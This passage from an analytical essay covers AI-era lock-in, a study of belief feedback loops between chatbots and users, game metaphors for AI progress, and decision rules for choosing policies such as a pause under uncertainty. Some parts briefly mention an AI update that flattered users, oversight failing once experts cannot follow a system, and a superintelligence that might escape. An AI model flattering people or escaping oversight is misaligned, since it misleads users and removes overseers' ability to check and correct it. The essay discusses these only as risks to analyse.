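- **Immortality.** If Stalin had been able to copy his mind, the Politburo, the police and the army could all have consisted of Stalins.
- **Designed citizens.** A ruler who chooses what people want doesn't need to spy on them, because they will never rebel. Even without a dictator, each generation could fix its moral views in the next.
- **Self-modification.** A zealot might make himself unable to doubt his religion.
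- **Strong defence.** If star systems are easy to defend and hard to conquer, whoever claims them first may keep them indefinitely.

A regime doesn't have to secure permanent power at the start to end up with it. MacAskill imagines a world government that can entrench itself for ten years, uses those years to secure another twenty, then another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the chance of failure stays at 10 percent per period, the regime has a 35 percent chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years, and is almost certain to fall eventually. If the chance starts at 10 percent and halves each period, the regime has about an 81 percent chance of lasting forever. To have a real chance of permanence, a government therefore has to keep reducing its risk of failure per period quickly, even though each period is twice as long as the last. AI might make this possible,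 but holding power for the first ten years doesn't show that a government can do it.

MacAskill's most hopeful example is the American founders, whose liberal values have survived in recognisable form for 250 years. AI-enforced institutions might one day preserve those values for much longer. The example is better evidence of path dependence than of exact preservation, because many of the founders owned slaves, and their values have lasted partly because later Americans could reject some of them.

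He estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variance (a measure of how widely the possibilities are spread) in how valuable the future will be, mostly through causes other than extinction or AI takeover. This figure is a personal judgment, and it implies that most of the uncertainty will remain in 2100.

### A feedback loop between people and chatbots

A society might also become locked in without anybody wanting it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) suggests that language models learn people's beliefs from training data, repeat them to people, and then learn the strengthened beliefs from newer data. It defines lock-in as the point at which a set of beliefs becomes dominant and persistent, and argues that these beliefs may well be false.

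In one mathematical model, users each make noisy measurements of an unknown quantity and tell an AI what they believe. The AI combines their beliefs and reports the result to everyone. Users treat this report as independent evidence, although it is partly based on their own opinions, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI then learns from their increased confidence, and the loop repeats.

Whether the group finds the truth depends on the number of users multiplied by the AI's trust in each user and by each user's trust in the AI. A trust level of 1 means giving someone else's belief as much weight as one's own. The group finds the truth if the product is below 1, but if it is above 1, early random errors grow and the group becomes certain of something false. With 100 users and both trust levels at 0.1, the product is exactly at the threshold (100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1). In simulations with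 a product of 1.1, all 15 runs ended in a false belief.

Qiu and colleagues note that people trust each opinion less when there are more of them, so even a million users would not necessarily make lock-in almost inevitable. The model also keeps trust fixed over time, whereas real people usually stop trusting an adviser whose advice visibly fails. The danger is probably greater for moral and political beliefs, where mistakes are less obvious.

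Their second test used 100 simulated people, all played by GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model. Each started with an opinion from an online debating forum on a topic such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In every round they consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which had read all their opinions. On all four topics, opinions that started far apart had gathered near one extreme after 200 rounds, at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The result shows that the loop can work in ordinary language, but it is weak evidence about people, because the characters were all the same model, had instructions about how far to trust the authority, and got no new evidence from the world.

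The third test used 837,989 real conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year. Qiu's team measured how varied the concepts in users' messages were, focusing on those about morality, politics or religion. If the loop exists, variety should fall faster after a new version arrives, since that version has learned from more recent users. On the team's main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three version changes in the data.

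Other results were mixed. Over the whole period, variety in these value-laden concepts fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. When the team followed the most active 1 percent of users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant. A new version also changes many things at once, including what the chatbot is good at, so people may have started asking it for different things. And someone who writes about fewer subjects hasn't necessarily changed their opinions. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and want randomised experiments, which AI companies could easily run on their own chatbots.

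This loop is more like the QWERTY keyboard layout than a dictatorship, because no one defends the result. People could break it by checking facts elsewhere or by using models with different training. It would be more dangerous if a generation whose views had narrowed in this way wrote rules that AI then enforced forever.

### Locking in something good

Permanence is not bad in itself. The good ending in the two-state model is as permanent as the bad one, and a lasting ban on slavery seems much better than one the next government can repeal, because the option of owning slaves is not worth keeping. Finnveden and colleagues add that some stability may be necessary to prevent worse values from becoming permanent later.

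A permanent ban on slavery would be difficult to word. The amendment that abolished slavery in the United States in 1865 makes an exception for the punishment of crime. If AI had locked in that text, the exception would have become permanent. A ban written today would probably not cover digital minds, or might define slavery so broadly that it prohibited the use of ordinary computer programs.

Suppose an ordinary ban on slavery has a 0.1 percent chance of repeal each year, and each repeal brings slavery back for 50 years. Over 1,000 years, the expected total is about 45 years of slavery. Now suppose a permanent ban has a 5 percent chance of containing a mistake that allows some equally bad form of slavery forever. The expected total over the same period is then 50 years. If the chance of such a mistake is 1 percent, the total falls to 10 years, and the permanent ban is clearly better. So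 the case for locking in a rule depends more on being very sure of its content than on how important its subject is.

The means of enforcement create a further risk. An AI able to prevent slavery everywhere and forever could also prevent other things, and whoever controlled it might be tempted to expand what it prohibits. MacAskill warns that a world which commits itself only to some minimal moral norms could slide into a much more thorough lock-in.

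Finnveden and colleagues suggest making institutions stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as voting or moral reflection. For slavery, this could mean a ban that voters may extend but never narrow. Voters could extend it to digital minds once they understood those minds better, and no later majority could bring back the slave trade. But they could never undo a mistaken extension, such as one that freed a dangerous AI on the ground that confining it was slavery.

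## Picturing AI progress as a game

People often describe progress in AI with words from games. Companies "unlock" capabilities, AI systems reach a new "level", and countries "race" until one "wins". Every game has rules about what players can undo, and people can easily apply those rules to AI without noticing. Someone used to reloading a saved game may underrate irreversible losses. The same person may also overrate how long advances and victories last, because in many games players never forget an invention and victories are permanent.

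### Civilization and its technology tree

Much of this picture comes from *Civilization*, a series of strategy games that the designer Sid Meier began in 1991. The player leads one people from 4000 BC to roughly the present, founding cities, fighting neighbours and paying for research. Research follows a technology tree like the one in Intelligence Rising. Play the Past's *Science Grows On Trees* explains how this works in *Civilization II*. Taxes and citizens who work as scientists produce research points, and players get the invention they have chosen once they have enough points. Players say that the alphabet "unlocks" writing, which lets them build libraries and train diplomats. Researching literacy requires both writing and a code of laws.

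Ghys's *Technology Trees* traces the idea to a 1980 board game, also called *Civilization*, and credits Meier with the first video game version. FictionTalk's *Humankind and the Tech Tree* instead credits *Mega-Lo-Mania*, released the same year as Meier's more famous game. Slocombe, in *Playing Games with Technology*, reports that the *Civilization* video game series had sold over 33 million copies by 2016 and worries that players absorb its view of history, though sales don't show what players believe.

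Soren Johnson, the lead designer of *Civilization IV*, told Ghys that he made the game's technology tree by writing about 80 innovations on slips of paper, pinning them to a cork board, joining them with rubber bands, and rearranging them until he was happy. In the finished game, players must discover mysticism, philosophy, nationalism and the corporation before they can invent robotics. Johnson accepts that this is a deterministic model of history, but he defends it because players would have no reason to choose one path over another if they didn't know what each would give them.

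### Game language in talk about AI

Officials mostly talk about a race. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) calls itself "America's roadmap to win the race". Its introduction, which CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) reprints with comments, says the country must win "just like we won the space race". AFP's *Trump admin unveils AI strategy to maintain US dominance* (2025) quotes David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, as saying "we want the United States to win that race".

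*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects more examples from both American parties. In one, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, said that "speed wins" in military AI and that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment. He said this while ordering the armed forces to build AI into a variety of military systems.

Game words are hard to avoid. Even Arbel and Tokson, two law professors who want to abandon the race metaphor, write that researchers expected a new technique to "unlock new capabilities". The Digital Antiquarian's *The Game of Everything, Part 10*, an essay on *Civilization*, lists the merging of human and artificial intelligence as one of the "endgames for humanity" that people have proposed. In chess, an endgame is the last phase, when few pieces remain and strong players can often calculate the result, but nobody can calculate how things will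 turn out for humanity.

### A tree that everyone can see

Some technologies do depend on others. Nobody could have built a car without wheels, or trained today's language models on the computers of 1990. Knowing these dependencies helps a scenario writer rule out impossible sequences of events.

*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) gives another reason to think that part of the map is fixed. Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture" holds that, unless research effectively stops, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that possible technologies could provide. If they neglect one line of research, better instruments and general knowledge will in time make it so easy that even a tiny effort succeeds. The distant future may therefore be easier to predict than the near future in some respects. Bostrom compares this to a traveller whose location after one hour is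 unpredictable, but who will have reached her destination after five.

The conjecture is about which capabilities people end up with, so it supports a fixed list of capabilities better than a fixed order of discovery. Bostrom says that the results may depend on that order, as well as on laws, institutions and chance. He also says the conjecture could be false if a capability stayed out of reach however long people tried, or if nobody ever developed the one technology that would provide it. The conjecture doesn't apply to a society that gives up research, as a very cautious locked-in institution might. And because it has no deadline, it is hard to see what could refute it. It is a good reason to doubt that a country can prevent a technology forever by refusing to fund it, but it is little help in predicting what will exist in 2040. A ten-year delay can still matter a great deal if researchers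 learn how to align AI in the meantime.

Unlike real researchers, *Civilization* players can see the whole technology tree before they start. Even the game's designers, working from hindsight, keep redrawing it. Slocombe compares how six editions treat computers. In 1991 they required mathematics and electronics, and in 2010 electronics and mass media. In *Civilization II* miniaturisation leads to computers, while *Civilization III* has the reverse. If designers can't agree on what led to computers, a tree of machines that nobody has built will be much less reliable.

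Players of *Civilization* can also see from the tree which technologies are possible, such as gunpowder, but AI companies often don't know whether an approach will work until somebody tries it. When the leading company succeeds, its rivals learn that the approach works. Arbel and Tokson give the example of o1, a model that spends extra computing power on reasoning before it answers. OpenAI said little about its methods when it released o1 in September 2024, but the release showed rivals that the approach worked at scale. Four months later, the Chinese firm DeepSeek released its own reasoning model.

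### Inventing, using and forgetting

*Civilization* also makes every discovery permanent. Slocombe notes that a people reduced to a single city still keeps everything it ever learned. In the Historical Games Network's *The Digital Dark Ages and the Trouble with Tech Trees*, the medieval historian Robert Houghton adds that the games often imply that a whole society adopts a technology as soon as someone discovers it. Meier has called this "an optimist, progress-based view" and admits that the game leaves out the Dark Ages.

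Real societies do forget how to make things. In the 1980s the United States made a secret material, code-named Fogbank, for some of its nuclear warheads. When it needed more around 2000, it had kept few records of the process, and most of the people who understood it had retired or left. Relearning it took years and tens of millions of dollars, and engineers found that the original process had depended on an impurity nobody had known was important. Builders in western Europe made little use of Roman-style concrete for centuries after the empire fell.

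These cases show that a technique can depend on particular people, suppliers and habits as well as on written knowledge. The same is true of the most advanced AI, which needs chips that only a few factories can make. But we can't rely on techniques being forgotten. Americans recovered Fogbank partly because they knew it could exist, and anyone with a copy of a model's published weights can run the model without knowing how to train one.

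South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then deliberately given them all up. It secretly built six, then took them apart and destroyed design documents before joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. This reversed its decision to have the weapons, but its engineers still knew the physics and the country kept its enriched uranium, so it could have started again.

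The case was unusually easy because a single government owned all six bombs, no company was making money from them, and the wars on the country's borders were ending. An AI system that thousands of firms depend on would be much harder to withdraw. But the example shows that a society doesn't have to keep using whatever it has invented.

The word "unlock" blurs this distinction because it covers everything from a laboratory result to a change in how millions of people live. A company might discover that its new model can help design a virus and decide not to release the model. A hospital might buy a system and never use it to treat patients. Bostrom says of his own conjecture that gaining a capability does not mean people will use it in a particular way, or at all. A scenario should therefore give separate dates for when AI can do something, when companies sell it, and when people depend on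 it. Reversing course usually gets harder at each stage.

An alignment method might work on one AI system and fail on the next, so researchers might have to solve the problem again for each new kind of system. But people also talk about "solving" alignment as if it were a technology on the tech tree, like medicine in *Civilization*, which works for the rest of the game once a player has discovered it.

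### Levels that prepare the player

In 2024 OpenAI shared a five-level scale with its employees. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists the levels from a document that Bloomberg obtained, and Fortune (2024) reports that the company placed the chatbots of the time at Level 1. Google DeepMind had published its own scale in 2023, which *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises.

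| Level | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | No AI |
| 1 | Chatbots, which can converse | Emerging: about equal to an unskilled person |
| 2 | Reasoners, which solve problems at a human level | Competent: 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3 | Agents, which can take actions | Expert: 90th percentile |
| 4 | Innovators, which can aid invention | Virtuoso: 99th percentile |
| 5 | Organizations, which can do the work of one | Superhuman: better than everyone |

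"Level 3" means a kind of activity on OpenAI's scale and a standard of performance on DeepMind's. DeepMind also rates how general a system is and, separately, how autonomous it is. It classes the Go-playing program AlphaGo as a virtuoso in a narrow field.

Scales like these are useful because they let people say more than whether a system is AGI, and because a government could require stronger safeguards at each level. They are misleading if people expect the levels to work like those in a game, where designers arrange the difficulty so that players learn in each level the skills they need for the next, and nobody reaches the fifth without finishing the fourth.

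AI can reach the levels out of order. AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, was aiding research before ChatGPT existed, although OpenAI's scale puts aiding invention three levels after conversation. (OpenAI may have had only general systems in mind.) Success at one level also doesn't guarantee that people are ready for the next. Suppose a company keeps its AI safe by having experts check its work. Checking gets harder as the system approaches the 99th percentile, and even after years of good results it may fail completely once no expert can follow what the system is doing.

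Level 5, the highest on DeepMind's scale, has no upper limit. It includes both a system slightly better than the best human and one a million times better, so it could cover a much wider range of ability than all the other levels combined.

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) is even more like a game, with numbered "level gates" and a stage called "Baby AGI". To pass the gate for self-improving AI, a system has to keep improving in at least one field for seven days in a row and leave a record of its changes that auditors can check. Such exact conditions are useful because outsiders can test them. But passing the gate doesn't show that anyone can control what the system becomes.

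In a game, the designer sets the levels and the player can't change them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds that DeepMind's framework still doesn't fully specify how percentiles correspond to levels, and that there is no fixed procedure for changing the levels or the tests. DeepMind could therefore revise the scale that grades its own products.

Even a fair scale reduces many abilities to one number. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), instead proposes a profile of ten abilities, including memory, reasoning and social cognition. AI systems and a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would do the same tasks, and the profile would show the percentile each system reaches among those adults on each ability.

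Suppose a system is at the 95th percentile on nine of these abilities and at the 5th on metacognition, its knowledge of its own thinking. Its average is 86, not far below DeepMind's "expert" level, but its profile would show that it is very bad at noticing its own mistakes. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that several of the abilities, including metacognition, lack good tests. They also acknowledge that a profile doesn't show what a system tends to do, such as how willing it is to take risks. These tendencies may matter more for long-run outcomes than any score.

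### One player with one score

A *Civilization* player decides everything for a whole people. Slocombe lists this among the series' basic assumptions, since each civilisation is a single society with one goal and researches one invention at a time. The comparison with AI progress is partly fair, because governments can do a lot to steer research by funding it or blocking chip sales.

But America does not act as a single player, since its AI companies compete with each other, its states pass their own laws, and many of its voters would like AI to slow down. According to Arbel and Tokson, Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and published it in 2017, after which OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In a game this would count as one move by one side, even though OpenAI gained, Google lost its lead, and Chinese companies could read the paper too.

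People who want their country to reach AGI first often say what "we" would do with it. In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, Gwern asks who this "we" is and why anyone should expect it to carry out the plan. A researcher who helps her country win may have no say in what its president does next.

There isn't one score either. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five races between the United States and China:

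- to innovate;
- to bring AI into national security organisations;
- to bring it into the economy while managing disruption;
- to shape the world's AI industry;
- to the bottom.

They think the United States may be narrowly ahead in the sprint to AGI but is much weaker in the other four races. Picturing five races is better than picturing one, although the last, a race to the bottom, shows the limits of the metaphor because everybody should want to lose it.

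Some games model technological progress more realistically. Play the Past's *Social Construction of Technology in Games* praises *Crusader Kings II*, set in medieval Europe, for letting society influence technology, though it grants that a tree of inevitable advances is easier to design. According to FictionTalk, some inventions in *Victoria II* appear at random, and players can only create conditions that make them more likely. This is closer to the position of a real government, which can fund laboratories but can't guarantee that they will make a particular discovery.

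### A victory that ends the game

A *Civilization* game can end when somebody launches a spacecraft, conquers the other players, or dominates the world's culture or economy. Extinction would be just as final, and so would any other absorbing state (one that can't be left), if a society can really enter one. After most real victories, however, life goes on and the winners still have to deal with the losers.

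Arbel and Tokson argue that competition over AI has no finish line. Knowledge leaks through published papers, hired staff, espionage, and distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic has reported that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Racing ahead can therefore speed up the rival too. Arbel and Tokson think a lasting win in a military race would require conquering or permanently disabling the other side, and that politicians who want this should say so.

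Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* points out that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years, and that estimates of the American lead in AI have fallen from 12–14 months to two or three, even as the United States tightened chip export controls. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* also rejects the idea of a single finish line and a single winner.

Gwern asks what a country would do with a one-year lead in AI. It could sabotage its rival's computers, threaten air strikes, sell the technology, or enjoy a year of rapid growth until the rival caught up. The United States faced the same choice with its nuclear monopoly after 1945. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured bombing the Soviet Union before it could build its own nuclear weapons, which might have preserved the monopoly, but nobody was going to do it. Gwern concludes that people who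 want to race should name a plan they would really carry out.

The strongest reply is that AI might improve itself. If two countries' systems both double in capability every month and one is three months ahead, it will always be eight times as capable as the other (2 × 2 × 2). If both instead gain the same fixed amount each month, the leader is a third ahead after a year and less than 3 percent ahead after ten years. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns, along with shortages of hardware and electricity, so they think the follower would catch up. But they admit that some leads last. A few companies and countries have stayed ahead for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips.

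Their case is convincing for ordinary AI products, where companies overtake each other all the time. It is weaker for an intelligence explosion, because even a brief eightfold lead might be enough to disarm a rival, though nobody knows whether it would be. The belief that a victory would be permanent is dangerous whether or not it is true, as the attacks on leading teams in Intelligence Rising suggest.

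### Saving and reloading

Players of *Civilization* can save the game before a risky attack and reload it if the attack fails. If an attack has a 10 percent chance of success, a player who can try it up to 20 times has an 88 percent chance of winning at least once (1 − 0.9^20), compared with 10 percent for a player who can't reload. Each attempt is equally risky in both cases, but a player who reloads will probably remember the attack as fairly easy.

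Real players do better still because they learn from each defeat. The game resets the enemy for the next attempt, but the players remember where it was hiding. An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to learn from it.

AI developers can sometimes reload, because they save copies of a model during training and can return to an earlier one if something goes wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it flattered users too much. The ability to go back is a good reason to test systems where mistakes do little harm. But restoring the old model didn't undo the conversations people had already had with the new one, and a backup can't reverse a death or the theft of a model's weights.

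Game designers also make sure that players can win, so someone stuck in a well-made game can assume that a solution exists and keep looking. Nobody has checked whether people can align a superintelligence in the time available. Confidence that there must be a way comes from a habit learned in games rather than from evidence.

Designers also remove unpleasant consequences if players dislike them. The first *Civilization* included pollution, nuclear accidents and global warming. According to The Digital Antiquarian, most players didn't find these much fun, so the designers of the sequels gradually scaled them back. Houghton notes that a later expansion, *Gathering Storm*, brought back severe climate change, with rising seas that flood the coasts. The harms of progress in these games depend on what players enjoy, so they are a poor guide to the harms AI will cause.

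Some games don't allow reloading. *Rogue* (1980) and the many games that copy it delete the saved game when the character dies. Players soon learn to look before entering a room, keep something in reserve for an escape, and avoid fights they might lose. These habits are also good when facing a danger that allows only one attempt, so such games answer part of the objection. But the player, unlike humanity, can start again with a new character, and most people win only after many deaths.

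### Drawing balls from an urn

Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) instead compares invention to pulling balls out of a giant urn. White balls are beneficial, grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and a black ball would be a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it. In a shorter version for Aeon, he says we have avoided a black ball by luck, not by care, and warns that we couldn't put one back because "we can invent but we can't un-invent".

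The urn is a better picture than the technology tree because players can't see what is inside, have no guarantee that they can win, and can't reload. It also shows why a good record is less reassuring than it seems. If 100 civilisations drew from such urns and 90 were destroyed, all ten survivors would have drawn only white and grey balls.

If the completion conjecture is true, people will eventually draw any black ball in the urn. Suppose the urn holds 1,000 balls, one of them black, and people draw them in random order. The chance of drawing the black ball in the first 100 draws is 10 percent, and it rises to 100 percent if they keep going until the urn is empty.

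But people don't draw at random, because they decide which research to pay for, and one invention can change how dangerous another is. Learning to design new viruses might be a grey ball if people could already make vaccines within days, but a black one if they couldn't. Bostrom allows for this in the full paper, where a black ball may also be a technology that destroys civilisation "by default", meaning unless society changes how it governs itself. This correction is sensible, but it makes a ball's colour depend partly on the society that draws it.

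Like the tree, the urn exaggerates permanence. South Africa was able to stop using its ball even though it couldn't put it back in the urn. Stopping wouldn't help against a technology that kills everyone at once, but it could help against a slower danger, such as an economy that gradually stops needing people.

### Questions for any comparison

A few questions can show where a comparison holds. The table applies them to the Action Plan's comparison between AI and the race to the Moon.

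| Question | Race to the Moon | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Do the competitors know what they are trying to reach? | Yes, a landing and a safe return | Only roughly, since definitions of AGI differ |
| Who makes the decisions? | Two governments | Many companies and governments with different aims |
| Who suffers if it goes wrong? | Mainly astronauts and taxpayers | Possibly everyone |
| Can they try again after a failure? | Yes | Often, but not after a large enough catastrophe |
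| What does the winner have a few years later? | Prestige | Perhaps a lead of a few months, perhaps lasting control |
| Does being able to do it mean continuing to do it? | No, the last landing was in 1972 | No, but stopping is harder once people depend on it |

For long-run outcomes, the most important difference is what happens after a failure. In January 1967 a fire during a launch rehearsal killed three American astronauts. NASA redesigned the capsule, and two of their colleagues walked on the Moon two and a half years later.

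## Choosing actions when the scenario is unknown

A government has to choose an AI policy before it knows which scenario it is in, and it may not get a second attempt. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for this situation. People who agree on all the facts can still reach different answers because they follow different rules.

### Four rules and three policies

Suppose a government can accelerate AI development, license it (so that only companies that pass inspections may train the most powerful systems), or pause the training of more powerful systems while safety research catches up. It considers three scenarios. In "Plateau", AI hardly improves further. In the other two, AI becomes superhuman and proves either easy or hard to align. The government gives Plateau and Easy alignment a 40 percent chance each, and Hard alignment 20 percent. The invented scores show how good each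 result would be, with 0 meaning as good as today.

| Policy | Plateau | Easy alignment | Hard alignment | Expected value | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 50 | 100 | −40 | 52 | −40 | 70 |
| License | 45 | 70 | 0 | 46 | 0 | 30 |
| Pause | 20 | 20 | 30 | 22 | 20 | 80 |

One rule is to choose the policy with the highest expected value, which is the average of its scores weighted by their probabilities. For acceleration this is 0.4 × 50 + 0.4 × 100 − 0.2 × 40 = 52, so the government should accelerate.

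A more cautious government could compare only the worst scores. Pausing never scores below 20, so it has the best worst case.

Another approach is to choose the policy with the lowest maximum regret. Regret is the gap between a policy's score and the best score any policy gets in the same scenario. Under Hard alignment, pausing gets the best score, 30, and acceleration gets −40, so acceleration has a regret of 70. Licensing's regret is never more than 30, which is the lowest maximum of any policy.

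Finally, the government could look for a robust action, one that does acceptably well in many scenarios. If a regret of 30 or less is acceptable, licensing passes in all three scenarios and each of the other policies passes in two.

Licensing ranks first on both regret and robustness here, but the two rules can disagree when there are more scenarios. Suppose a policy has a regret of 10 in 990 scenarios and 90 in another ten. The policy does very well if we count the scenarios with acceptable results, but very badly if we look only at its largest regret.

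### What each rule takes for granted

Expected value suits people who trust their probabilities and think a big enough gain can make up for a chance of disaster. Small changes in the probabilities or the scores can change which action comes first. If the government put the chance of Hard alignment above about 30 percent, and split the rest equally between the other scenarios, licensing would have the highest expected value, and above about 56 percent, pausing would. Licensing would also come first if the disaster scored below −70 instead of −40, and many people would give human extinction a much lower score than that. *The Economics of p(doom)* finds that its results are extremely sensitive to how much people dislike risk.

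The best-worst-case rule needs no probabilities. It suits people who think some outcomes, such as a terrible absorbing state, are so bad that no benefit could justify risking them. But only each policy's worst case counts. If acceleration and licensing each scored a million under Plateau and Easy alignment, a government following the rule would still pause. The rule also gives no guidance when every policy could end in extinction, as a pause could if a secret project continued.

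Minimising regret doesn't need probabilities either, and it treats missing a benefit as just as bad as suffering an equal harm. Someone who thinks it is worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one would reject that. Adding an option that the rule rejects can also change which of the other options it selects. Suppose a general proposes a crash programme that would score 0 under Plateau, 160 under Easy alignment and −100 under Hard alignment. Its largest regret is 130, so nobody following the rule would choose it. But its 160 is now the best score under Easy alignment, which raises licensing's largest regret to 90, while acceleration's stays at 70. A government following the rule would therefore switch from licensing to acceleration.

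Looking for a robust action suits groups whose members disagree about probabilities and would settle for a good enough result. They still have to define "good enough", and in this example the top-ranked policy depends on that definition. Licensing ranks first if the limit on regret is 30, acceleration if the limit is 10, and pausing if the requirement is instead a score of at least 20.

Every decision rule involves ethical judgments, because the scores it uses depend on how people rank outcomes. Someone who objects to being governed by a kind AI would put different scores in the table.

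### Robust decision making at RAND

Robert Lempert and other researchers at RAND turned the search for robust actions into a method called robust decision making. Instead of trying to predict the long-term future, Lempert and colleagues look for actions today that will serve people's long-term interests. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* says the method combines scenarios with the calculations of risk analysts. It works roughly like this:

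1. The people involved agree on their goals, some possible policies and a list of uncertainties.
2. A computer model calculates how each policy would do in hundreds or thousands of futures.
3. Analysts search the results for the conditions in which a policy fails.
4. They improve the policy, or think of a new one, and run the model again.

*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes an early example, in which Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, subsidies for clean technology, and a combination of the two across 1,611 sets of plausible assumptions. The combination could beat the tax alone if energy users differed in their preferences and if either the technology brought greater returns at large scale or users learned about it by adopting it. Robalino and Lempert also calculated how likely severe climate damage and these market conditions would have to be for the combination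 to be better. Such thresholds are useful when probabilities are uncertain. An official who can't say whether the chance of Hard alignment is 40 or 50 percent may still be sure that it is above 30, which is enough to reject acceleration in the invented table.

The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad worry that the method relies on hidden probabilities, because counting the scenarios in which a policy does well seems to treat them all as equally likely. With a regret limit of 10, acceleration passes in two of the three scenarios and pausing in one. If analysts split Hard alignment into three versions with the same scores, acceleration passes in two of five and pausing in three of five, even though nothing in the world has changed. Mogensen and Thorstad think this worry may have an answer. They also compare the method to approval voting, in which voters can support every candidate they find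 acceptable. But they note that there is little evidence that the method leads to good long-run decisions, because nobody has seen the long-run results yet.

The method is also harder to apply to AI than to the climate, because it needs a model. A thousand futures generated by one untested model of an intelligence explosion may all contain the same mistake.

Some robust actions are easy to find without a computer. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments hire technical experts, learn to test AI systems, track trends in capability, and set up forums for international coordination. These steps would help whether transformative AI arrived in 2030 or 2050. But they cost money that could go to other problems, and Sarma and colleagues warn that people can justify almost any amount of precaution by pointing to a small chance of catastrophe.

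### Option value

The government in the table has to choose once and for all. Real governments can often put off part of a decision until they learn more, and economists have worked out what this is worth. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered development that would permanently change the environment. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners often replace an uncertain benefit with its average, and Henry proved that this leads them to make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind taking risks.

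Suppose a government is considering an irreversible step that is equally likely to be worth +100 or −80. Taking it now is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 80 = 10 on average. If research could first reveal which value is correct, but doing it reduces the outcome's value by 5, the government could take the step only when it is worth +100 and otherwise do nothing, for a value of 0. The average would be 50, or 45 after subtracting 5 for the research, so learning first is better by 35.

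Option value is the extra value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula:

option value = (the average of the best results) − (the best of the average results)

In this case, the best result with the research is 100 if the step is good and 0 if it is bad, which averages 50. Without it, taking the step averages 10 and never taking it gives 0, so the better choice averages 10. The option value is therefore 50 − 10 = 40, before subtracting the cost of the research. This value can't be negative, because extra information never forces anyone to choose worse, and it doesn't depend on disliking risk.

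The government should sacrifice up to 40 to learn the answer. If waiting would mean losing 45, perhaps because people would die of diseases that AI could have cured, it should take the step now. Irreversibility is a drawback to weigh against the benefits, so an irreversible action can still be the right one, as Fisher and Hanemann (1985) stress in *Quasi-Option Value*.

The research also has to be accurate enough to justify waiting. If it gives the right answer 80 percent of the time, learning first is worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 100 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 80 − 5 = 27. At 60 percent it is worth 9, slightly less than acting now.

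### When waiting also closes options

So far the choice has stayed open while the government waited. Suppose instead that a rival might take a similar step first. This would be worth −40 to the government, which would also lose its own chance to act. If the probability of this is *r*, waiting is worth:

(1 − *r*) × 50 − *r* × 40 − 5 = 45 − 90*r*

With no risk from the rival, waiting is still worth 45. At a 20 percent risk it is worth 27, and at 50 percent it is worth nothing. Acting now is worth 10, so waiting is better only if the risk is below 35 ÷ 90, or about 39 percent.

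Waiting can close options even without a rival. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) includes an exercise about a planner who can cut carbon emissions now or wait to learn how sensitive the climate is. Waiting can be best if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly. If they learn slowly and a tipping point is close, the planner should cut emissions early, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. The costs of a policy can be permanent too. The OECD gives the example of money spent on fishing boats, which owners can't easily use for anything else.

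Sometimes the only way to get the information is to act. An oil company may have to drill a well to find out whether there is any oil. Fisher and Hanemann agree that this strengthens the case for some development, but they think developing in order to learn is often unnecessary, since biologists can study a forest without anyone cutting it down. AI developers can learn a lot from laboratory tests, but perhaps not how millions of people will misuse a system.

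A limited trial is a possible compromise. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a firm that can deploy an AI system, wait, or run a pilot. In the pilot, the firm spends a limited amount, learns how to use the system, and can still abandon it afterwards. For this to work, the possible harm from the trial must also be limited, which is true of trying out an AI system on one hospital ward but not of trying out a superintelligence that might escape.

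### Why people disagree about pausing AI

Two people can agree that building superintelligence would be irreversible, and on every payoff in the rival example, but still disagree about a pause because they differ on how likely the rival is to go first. Someone who puts that chance at 10 percent values waiting at 36 and wants to pause, while someone who puts it at 60 percent values waiting at −9 and wants to go ahead.

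People who favour a pause say that society may get only one attempt at superintelligence, so learning how to align it first is very valuable. They also doubt that racing holds rivals back, because ideas leak, and Kokotajlo expects that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. Suppose acting first only halves the chance that the rival takes the step, which would still bring a loss of 40. Acting now is then worth 10 − 20*r*, and waiting remains better until the risk reaches 50 percent instead of 39.

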